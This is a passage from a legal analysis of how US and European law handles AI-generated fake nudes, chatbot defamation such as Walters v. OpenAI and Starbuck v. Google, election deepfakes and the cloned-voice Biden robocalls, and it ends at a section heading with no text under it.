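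Dropping the counter-notice is defensible. It would have let someone who posted a fake nude demand its return unless the victim sued, and few people have a legitimate reason to post such a picture. The lack of any penalty for false notices is harder to justify, because people will use the procedure against lawful material too. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical commentary published on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the removal system may reach a wider range of material than the crimes do. The victim's notice doesn't have to address harm or public concern, while a prosecutor would have to address both.

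The copyright model also suits victims badly because it relies on them to find the images. A film studio knows what it owns and can pay people to search for copies, but a woman may not know that a fake of her exists. Mallory Jones, whose account RAINN gave to Minnesota legislators, did not find out for more than seven months that a man had posted deepfakes of her on several pornographic sites, where each had hundreds of thousands of views. The duty to remove identical copies is also designed for a single picture that people keep sharing. Someone with an image generator can make a slightly different picture in seconds, and the victim then has to send another notice.

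Copied definitions have also left it unclear whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove deepfakes. The criminal part of the act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts generally presume that different terms mean different things, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove fakes. The better reading is that it does, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The titles of the offences also use the word "authentic" to single out real images, which would be unnecessary if "intimate visual depictions" already excluded fakes.

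### Why an image generator may escape the act

The removal duty applies to a "covered platform", meaning a website or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for content made by its users, or one that publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. X clearly qualifies as a forum, but it is unclear whether an app is a forum if it returns a picture privately to the person who asked for it. A dedicated nudification service might qualify under the second test, since nonconsensual images are its business, but the argument is weaker for a general-purpose tool whose users mostly want something else.

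Even if a generator does qualify, its duty begins when a victim complains about a published image, so she cannot report one that exists only on a man's phone.

The crimes are similarly limited because they require someone to "knowingly publish" an image. The act does not define either word. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court could hold that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it, although at least one federal court has read "publishing" in another section of the same older statute to include direct messages. Under the narrower reading, a company whose software returns a fake nude to one user could argue that it did not publish the picture. It could also argue that nobody at the company knew about it.

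Congress regulated what happens after someone makes a picture, as it would for a leak. Taking a photograph that later leaked was usually innocent, so there was no earlier stage to regulate, but when a picture is fabricated, a company has supplied the tool and often done all the skilled work.

### Minnesota goes after the tool

Minnesota's legislators started at the earlier stage. In February 2026 three women told a House committee about a man who had made sexual deepfakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said she and her husband had known him for years and he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, had never taken or exchanged a nude picture. The two houses passed the bill by a combined 197 votes to one.

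Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, as passed, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an "intimate part" that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted. The victim can sue for up to three times actual damages, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The act exempts software that requires the user to apply substantial technical or artistic skill.

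The definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025) changed after the bill was introduced. The original version used the definition from the state's existing civil law on deepfakes. That definition resembles the one in the civil revenge porn law, which Minnesota Legislature's *2016 Minnesota Statutes* (2016) gives as the genitals, pubic area, anus or an exposed female nipple. An amendment published by the Minnesota House of Representatives replaced the bill's original definition with the one from the criminal sexual conduct code. Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) gives that definition as "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being".

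This list of body parts works well for its original purpose, which includes cases of unwanted touching. A man who gropes a woman's inner thigh has wronged her whether or not she is wearing trousers, so the list does not have to say that the part is uncovered. It also doesn't need to distinguish men's chests from women's. Applied to pictures, the same words cover many ordinary images. If a clothes shop's app generates a realistic picture of a customer in a swimsuit, the picture shows her inner thighs, so the shop has apparently nudified her under this definition.

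The legislators may have wanted a broad list because they had seen the Grok images. A definition that includes buttocks and breasts covers the bikini pictures that the federal one misses. But the sexual conduct code never punishes anybody just for touching an inner thigh. Its offences also require other elements, such as force, the victim's age or her lack of consent, which separate an assault from a massage. HF 1606 copied the list without these elements. According to a Minnesota House of Representatives summary, Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, described its target in debate as an AI feature used "without the victim's consent", but the act does not mention consent.

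### xAI's challenge

On 27 July 2026, five days before Minnesota's nudify ban took effect, xAI sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and covers much lawful speech, including pictures without nudity. One of its examples was a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. xAI also objected that the ban holds it liable regardless of what it knew or intended, even though its rules forbid users to undress real people. Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the state would punish xAI "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

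The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that took no side on whether to block Minnesota's HF 1606 but criticised its breadth. Federal law requires the offender to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only when the person has not consented. HF 1606 has none of those limits. The department gave the example of an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but HF 1606 might.

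The State replied to the point about nudity in its memorandum. It argued that the law is concerned with showing parts of a person's body that he did not choose to show in that picture. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo has made that choice, but a man photographed fully clothed has not, and his dignity suffers if software puts him in a Speedo. On this view, the inner thigh belongs on the list because a person may decide whether to show his thighs, just as he may decide whether to show his genitals.

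This is a coherent account of the harm, and it answers much of the ridicule about shirtless men. It also makes the missing consent element harder to defend. If the wrong is taking a choice away from somebody, a woman who alters her own photograph has suffered no wrong. The State answered that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so the law only denies her one way of getting it. That may show the burden on her is small, but it does not explain what the State gains by imposing it. A better defence would have been that a company cannot easily tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed, and that a user who wants to undress a classmate will claim to be the classmate.

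The State also argued that the law regulates a tool, not speech. It compared a nudification feature with a lock pick, whose sale has nothing to do with reading, even if the pick opens a bookshop. It also drew on *Grokster*, a 2005 copyright case in which the Supreme Court reasoned that when a widely shared product causes huge numbers of infringements, pursuing each user may be impossible and the only practical course is to pursue the distributor. That reasoning applies fairly well to Grok. By xAI's account, it suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation in 2026 alone. Pursuing users afterwards leaves most of the harm unaddressed, particularly as more than half of victims don't know who made the pictures.

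But *Grokster* gives the State less support on knowledge. The Supreme Court held the distributor liable because it had encouraged people to infringe, whereas HF 1606 treats a company that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want" the same as one whose safeguards someone has evaded.

The State answered the objection about satire by saying that the realism requirement exempts parody because nobody believes a parody, which makes the law depend on deception again. But elsewhere in the same memorandum, the State says that the injury to dignity happens at the moment of nudification, before anybody could be deceived. If so, a picture that viewers recognise as fake can also injure someone, and the law does not cover it. In the case of the woman in example A, the stranger's label might have helped the company that supplied the tool.

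### Safeguards in an older Minnesota law

Minnesota's Supreme Court had already considered a First Amendment challenge of this kind in *State v. Casillas* (2020), when it upheld the state's criminal revenge porn law. The defendant had taken sexual images from his ex-girlfriend's online accounts and shared them. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. They upheld the law because legislators had drafted it narrowly, and they pointed to particular safeguards, almost none of which are in HF 1606.

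| Safeguard | Revenge porn law upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of image | Sexual acts, or a short list of exposed body parts | Any part on the sexual conduct code's list |
| Consent | The offender knew, or should have known, that the person did not consent | Irrelevant |
| Privacy | The person reasonably expected privacy | Irrelevant |
| State of mind | Intentional sharing | None |
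| Exemptions | Medicine, police work and matters of public interest, among others | Software that requires technical skill |

Some of the differences don't count against the newer law. An expectation of privacy requirement would be as useless here as it was in New York. HF 1606 also imposes no prison sentences, and courts usually tolerate looser drafting in civil laws than in criminal ones. But legislators could have carried over the short list of body parts, the consent element and the public interest exemption with little trouble, and the list was in the bill when its sponsors introduced it.

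The State cited *Casillas* as showing that the Constitution does not protect revenge porn made with Grok, but the decision does not go that far. The court upheld a carefully drafted statute, and a challenger can now point to the safeguards in that statute to argue that a deepfake law lacks them.

### Where the case stands

No court has yet ruled on these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on 31 July. He noted in his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, which suggested that any harm to xAI was not immediate. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction for much the same reason. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that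 the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", given the undisputed harm from these tools.

The September ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such lawsuits. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that Judge Frank called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later in the case. The law was already having an effect. xAI had told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed there before the ruling.

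xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted its request and put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). An order of this kind is temporary and does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

The borrowed list of body parts may remain in use after the lawsuit ends. A criminal bill that the Minnesota Legislature published in May 2026 would make it an offence to create or share "nudification images", and it takes its definition of intimate parts from the same section of the sexual conduct code. This time the drafters put the word "nonconsensual" in the offence's title.

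## Defamation by deepfake and by chatbot

Victims of fabricated images and false accusations can also sue for defamation, a much older category that protects a person's reputation. In the United States, the person suing must usually prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her, published it to at least one other person, was at fault, and damaged her reputation. Many states presume damage if the statement is defamation per se, meaning that it accuses her of a crime or something similarly serious.

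How much fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. A private person usually has to show only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Since 1964 the US Supreme Court has required public officials, and later public figures, to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite. The rule protects people who criticise the powerful from ruinous damages for honest mistakes.

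The standard picture of defamation is a newspaper printing a lie about a man, which his neighbours read and believe. A labelled deepfake may leave nobody believing anything false, and when a chatbot produces the lie, it is hard to say who counts as the publisher.

### When viewers know the picture is fake

A picture can count as a false statement of fact. In 1994 a New York appeals court held that a photograph falsely suggesting a man had posed for explicit images was defamatory per se. Another American court reached the same conclusion about doctored sexual photographs of a youth soccer coach, which the defendant had linked to the coach's employer.

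In example A, the woman is recognisable and other people have seen the picture, so without the label she would have a reasonable claim. But Tshimbalanga (2024), in *A Not-So-Sexy Side of Porn*, points out that a defamatory image has to purport to be true, so a deepfake's maker can avoid liability by putting the word "fake" in the title. Even without a label, he can argue that nobody would believe a well-known actress had made a pornographic film. The label is less useful to him once somebody reposts the picture without it, but then the woman may have to sue the second person, who may not have known it was fake.

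A judge who dismissed her claim because of the label would be applying defamation law correctly, since nobody's opinion of her rests on a false belief, but her colleagues have still seen the image. The distortion comes when legislators assume that a label cures the harm. The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in 2019 but never passed, would have required makers to mark deepfakes as altered and punished people who didn't, including those who made sexual deepfakes to humiliate somebody. Under that bill, a man could have lawfully made the image to humiliate her as long as he added a watermark.

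Long before deepfakes, American courts had to decide whether people could sue over humiliating material that no one would believe. *Hustler* magazine published a parody advertisement suggesting that the preacher Jerry Falwell had had sex with his mother in an outhouse. According to AEI, an American think tank, the jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact, but found for him on a separate claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned that award in 1988, holding that a public figure cannot win such a claim over a parody like this without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Someone selling deepfakes of actresses labelled as fake could try to rely on the same ruling, although a court might well distinguish a sexual video from political satire.

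Private individuals have a better chance with a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and several scholars prefer it to defamation for deepfake victims. The victim must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused her severe emotional distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. Tshimbalanga calls it the most feasible of the existing claims but expects most victims to fail, because makers are often anonymous or can deny that they meant any harm, and courts may want evidence of physical symptoms as well as distress. Anonymity would defeat any civil claim. The point about intent seems overstated, since recklessness is normally enough, and a man who publishes a realistic nude of a real woman can hardly claim he was unaware that it might distress her. Courts have awarded large sums over real images, including $6.4 million in one case. The requirement of severe distress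 is a worse obstacle, because a woman who copes well may have no claim.

The other common proposal is false light, a privacy claim against somebody who publicises a highly offensive false impression of a person, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is. The impression need not damage the person's reputation, but it must be false, so the stranger's label could defeat this claim too. Most states that recognise false light also require the defendant to have reached the public at large, which may exclude a picture that circulated only within one office or school. New York does not recognise the claim.

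### Who the speaker is

No person wrote the false account of embezzlement in example C, and nobody at the company whose software produced it saw it before the user did. That company is the nearest thing to a speaker.

A company sued over its chatbot's statements probably cannot rely on Section 230, which covers only other people's posts. The Hoover Institution discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the provision does not protect AI-generated content. The company's own system composed the statements, even if it learned from other people's writing. A German court reached a similar result in a case against Google, whose AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. Google did not correct the summaries after a formal demand. According to ASIS International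 (2026), Google argued that the content was not its own, and the court replied that an overview does more than present a list of links. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Google would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

Treating the company as the publisher is sensible, since it designed the system and profits from it. But the other elements of defamation are built around a publisher that reads what it prints, which has made the American cases difficult.

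### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. It replied that it could not open links, but when he persisted, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. When Riehl asked for the full text, ChatGPT generated a fictitious complaint with the wrong case number, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

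Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds that the law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

The first was that the output did not defame Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document and that its training data ended on a date before the lawsuit began. According to OpenAI's court filing, the company also displayed a general warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

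These reasons differ greatly in how many cases they cover. Few users are on the board of the organisation they are asking about, but everybody sees the general warning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are finished. That would be a strange result, because a newspaper could not escape liability by printing a notice on every front page that some of its stories were invented. People also use chatbots because most of the answers are good enough to rely on. The employer in example C may have seen the warning many times and still not hire the man.

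The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Judge Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, and he could not because he had failed to show even negligence.

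Negligence is probably where defamation law fits chatbots worst. Courts usually ask how carefully a publisher checked a statement before printing it, but nobody checks a chatbot's answers one by one. The company instead chooses how to train the system, when to release it and which questions to let it answer, and defamation law offers little guidance on those choices. Comparing the company with its industry does not provide that guidance either, because, according to Goldman's blog, OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard.

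The third ground was lack of damage. Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, which also rebutted any presumption of harm, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. He would have deserved to lose under almost any law, so the case is a poor test of whether defamation law distorts the response to chatbots.

### A plaintiff who lost customers

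Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a much better claim. According to its lawsuit, AI Overviews falsely told people who searched for the company that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. He had in fact sued several other solar firms. Wolf River says customers saw the accusation and cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million from Google.

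The facts of Wolf River's suit against Google closely resemble those of a traditional newspaper defamation case. The readers were customers, not the plaintiff's allies, and some apparently believed what they read and acted on it. If Wolf River counts as a private figure, it needs to prove only negligence, but like Walters, it will have difficulty showing what a reasonable publisher does. Wolf River sued in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court, which as of late 2025 had not ruled on whether Google had defamed the company.

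### The Starbuck lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August before any court ruled on the claim, and Meta agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI.

Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in October 2025, lists 22 statements that the company's AI tools produced over about two months. Some accused him of raping a minor, abusing an ex-wife who does not exist and shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), a Delaware state judge, refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026.

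Google argued that Starbuck could not say who had read the statements. He responded partly by citing the chatbot's own output, which stated that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this claim even though, by his own account, the chatbot constantly produced false ones. The objection is fair, but at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the alleged facts are possible. Two people had also approached Starbuck in person about statements they had received from Google's AI.

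Judge Adams declined to follow *Walters* on disclaimers. In Delaware a plaintiff has to show only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. The complaint did not include Google's warnings, so she could not tell what any user had seen and left the matter for later.

Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice. American courts do not look for beliefs in a language model, which has none in the sense the law requires. When the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about its truth. Starbuck offered two ways of doing this. One was another chatbot answer, according to which Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives disagreed with politically. A language model has no reliable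 knowledge of its makers' motives, and Google says that manipulative prompts produced this answer. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Starbuck's second theory, that Google knew because he had told it, is more promising. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Judge Adams thought it possible that the letters had reached the people responsible and that they had done nothing, but she did not know what the letters contained. If they were about the Capitol attack, it is not obvious that anyone at Google would have learned from them that its software would invent a shooting. A warning that a newspaper's story is false applies to a fixed text, whereas a chatbot can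 keep generating new falsehoods about the same man. Starbuck may therefore have to argue that Google knew its system was unreliable about him in particular. That is more than knowing, as OpenAI did, that any answer might be false, but less than knowing that a specific statement is false.

The Illinois case of James Keene will test the same idea. Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that this continued long after he complained. Google argued that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe its overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google* (2026)), which is an awkward position for a company that puts them above its search results.

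| Case | False accusation | Did anyone believe it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzlement | No | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Lawsuit by the state for deceptive sales | Customers did, according to the company | In Minnesota state court in late 2025, with no ruling on the merits |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Taking part in the Capitol attack | Never decided | Settled, August 2025 |
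| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | At least one person did, according to Starbuck | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Murder | Not yet decided | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; amended complaint filed in October |

Starbuck and Keene could still lose their cases despite these rulings. Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than showing that it is possible.

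### Inaccurate data instead of a false statement

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation in the United States, since he was the only person known to have read the chatbot's answer. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that Norway also applies. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Holmen does not have to show that anyone else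 saw the accusation, that anybody at OpenAI was at fault or that his reputation suffered. Noyb also argues that a disclaimer cannot excuse inaccurate data.

This route avoids most of the problems in *Walters*, and it lets a private person who can't afford a lawsuit complain to a public authority. But the GDPR is a borrowed category too. Its accuracy rule suits a bank or hospital, where a clerk can find the wrong entry in somebody's file and change it. A language model has no file on Holmen. The false story came from patterns spread across the whole system, and a company can block answers about a name more easily than it can correct them. ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb says the false information may still be in the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, though their answers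 can contain it. On that view, Holmen has a right to a correct answer, which may be all he needs, but no right to a changed model. No regulator seems to have announced a decision on his complaint.

### Deepfakes of candidates

Some legislators based election deepfake laws on reputation. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video shortly before an election with intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result", and Minnesota used almost the same words in 2023. California's 2024 law, AB 2839, covered deceptive content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.

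A fake also harms the voters it deceives, and it can do so without damaging anyone's reputation. A video of a candidate rescuing people from a flood that never happened makes her look better. The robocall that imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024 told people not to vote, which did little harm to his reputation. The laws' broader phrases about electoral results and prospects may cover such cases, but they also extend the laws well beyond defamation.

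AB 2839 failed largely because of that breadth. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris call herself the ultimate diversity hire. California's governor said such videos should be illegal, and signed AB 2839 that September. The law exempted satire only if the video carried a label in text as large as any other text in it, which Kohls said would fill his whole screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

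Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the test that Minnesota's revenge porn law had passed, and was not persuaded that counterspeech and existing legal claims were inadequate. California had compared its law to defamation, but he replied in 2024 that it went further because it punished content that was only likely to do harm. It also let anyone who received the content sue, whereas only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. The drafters had borrowed the interest that defamation law protects without the elements that keep it within the First Amendment, much as Minnesota's legislators later did with the list of body parts in their nudification ban. A companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, was struck down because it conflicted with Section 230.

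California did have a reason to want something quicker than a defamation suit. Walters waited almost two years for a judgment, and a candidate facing a convincing fake has perhaps two weeks. Counterspeech may work well for someone as famous as Harris, but a school board candidate may not reach the people who saw the fake.

Minnesota's law is criminal. The defendant must know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is. This standard resembles actual malice, but it concerns how the recording was made rather than whether its message is true. The item must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. Kohls challenged this law too, together with state legislator Mary Franson. In January 2025, federal judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it, partly because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so was not at risk of prosecution. The realism requirement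 causes problems in laws about fake nudes, but it makes sense here because a voter who knows that a video is a joke has not been deceived. Judge Provinzino also excluded a statement by the state's misinformation expert, who had used ChatGPT to help prepare it and had cited articles that did not exist.

X filed a separate challenge to the law in April 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague, and that platforms would remove lawful political speech to avoid criminal penalties. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on those arguments.

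## Impersonation charges and cloned voices

The law of impersonation is much older than sound recording. In English election law, "personation" means voting as somebody else, and the usual example is a man who gives his neighbour's name at a polling station. A US federal offence covers anyone who pretends to be a federal officer and acts as one. In both, the offender presents himself as someone else and speaks or signs the lie himself.

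With a cloned voice, several people may share that role. Software learns from recordings how a person sounds and then generates speech the person never uttered. One man can order the message, another can make it, and a telephone company's equipment can play it to households that neither of them speaks to. In the second version of example B, in which thousands of households hear false instructions in an official's cloned voice, the caller may never say a word, so it is not obvious that he has presented himself as anyone.

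### The Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters answered calls from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for the general election: "Your votes make a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The calls appeared to come from Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, and gave her number to anyone who wanted to be removed from the call list.

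Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls and paying a magician $150 for the recording. He had previously worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, though the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that several county attorneys brought charges, which were tried before a single jury in Belknap County in June 2025. Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate.

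*Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (Ramer, 2025) describes felony charges alleging that Kramer tried to prevent or deter somebody from voting on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds or information". Each charge carried up to seven years in prison. The jury had to find that he used false or misleading information to try to keep people from voting. It did not matter whether anybody stayed at home or whose voice the voters heard, so Kramer could have committed this offence by reading out the same message as himself.

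The voice mattered to the misdemeanor charge because, under the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, the jury had to find that Kramer had placed a telephone call during which he "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, disputed both charges by arguing that the primary was not a real election and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar and threatened not to seat its delegates, though it later dropped the threat. Biden did not put his name on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes. Reid also argued that the message never mentioned Biden's name and never told anybody not to vote. The first half-dozen recipients to testify had understood it as telling them not to vote.

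Judge Elizabeth Leonard let the jury hear about the Democratic National Committee because its actions bore on Kramer's motive and intent. She also accepted as a fact that the state had held its primary as the law defines it, but told the jurors they did not have to agree, so they could decide that the election Kramer was accused of disrupting had not happened.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, and called it "my one good deed this year". Some of the evidence casts doubt on this. According to the prosecution, he paid the magician through his father's online bank account, invented a client when he wrote to a company that helped send the calls, and did not contact the authorities until the magician had publicly named him. But Sullivan testified that Kramer had phoned her months later and said he had used her number because he knew she would go to the police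 and the press (Associated Press, *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). A man who wanted publicity might well have done that, though Sullivan did not believe him.

On 13 June the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but juries don't give reasons for their verdicts. The argument about the primary could explain every acquittal by itself, since without an election there is no vote to suppress and arguably no candidate to impersonate. That argument would have worked just as well for a human mimic. So although this is the best-known prosecution over a cloned voice, it is poor evidence that impersonation law cannot cope with the technology.

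### Documents, names and voices

The candidate offence is hard to apply to voice clones, a problem the defence's reported arguments did not address. It requires the caller to represent *himself* as the candidate. Prosecutors alleged that Kramer had done so by his own conduct or that of another person, a common way of holding someone responsible for an accomplice's acts. But the magician had made an audio file; he had not called any voters or told them he was Biden. Nobody involved in the calls had done everything the offence describes.

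A court would probably have overlooked this. Someone who plays a recording to a voter is the caller, and if the recording sounds like Biden, he is passing the caller off as Biden. That is a small stretch compared with finding a forged instrument inside the Prestel computer, but a criminal defendant is still entitled to object to it.

New Hampshire has a related offence with a more suitable structure. Under *New Hampshire Statutes § 666:6 False Documents, Names or Endorsement*, it is a misdemeanor to try to influence votes by falsely claiming that another person wrote a letter or document. The offender doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, only to attribute words to someone who did not write them, which fairly describes what Kramer did with the Biden recording. However, this part of the offence covers only letters and documents. A second part extends to broadcasts and "other means of communication",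 but it concerns the false use of a person's name, and the recording did not contain Biden's name.

The provision dates from 1979, when a false attribution normally needed a signature or a name to be convincing. A voter who recognises a voice doesn't need to hear a name and is equally deceived without one, so an offence that leaves out voices is under-inclusive on any account of the harm. Prosecutors did not charge Kramer under this provision, though, so the gap cannot explain his acquittal.

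### When the voice only has to be artificial

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 fits cloned voices much better. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act. The ruling came less than three weeks after the Biden calls.

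Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act because people were tired of automated calls to their homes, and an automated call in a cloned voice is the same kind of intrusion. The elements of a claim concern the call itself and whether the household agreed to it. Liability doesn't depend on whether anyone was impersonated, what the listener believed, or whether the message contained a name. The act treats the person who answered as the injured party, and she can sue for $500 a call without proving any loss. Because the act already covered calls with no live speaker, the FCC had very little to adjust for cloned voices.

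The ruling mattered less for the Biden calls than its timing suggests, because they were recordings and the word "prerecorded" already covered them. It matters more for software that composes its replies during the conversation, since there is no recording and a company could otherwise argue that a voice modelled on a real person's is not artificial. The Supreme Court held in June 2025 that the FCC's interpretations of this act do not bind trial judges, but judges would probably still find that a generated voice is artificial.

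The act treats a call imitating the president the same as one from a bland synthetic receptionist, so it offers nothing to the person imitated, and it allows a call in a voice cloned without permission if the household has agreed to automated calls. The FCC's rules also allow a few noncommercial calls to home landlines without consent, including political ones.

In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different rule, which prohibits falsifying caller identification with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer broke the rule by using Sullivan's number, and the calls would have violated it in any voice. Using her number was also a kind of impersonation, but the law treats it as false information attached to a call, so the question of who spoke does not arise. The FCC also decided the matter itself on written submissions, so it did not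 have to persuade a jury that New Hampshire had held an election.

Kramer told the Associated Press during his trial that he would not pay the fine. The FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines, and there has been no public sign of a lawsuit or payment since then. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. The legal category fit the case, and the difficulty with Kramer is collecting the fine.

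### New Hampshire's deepfake felony

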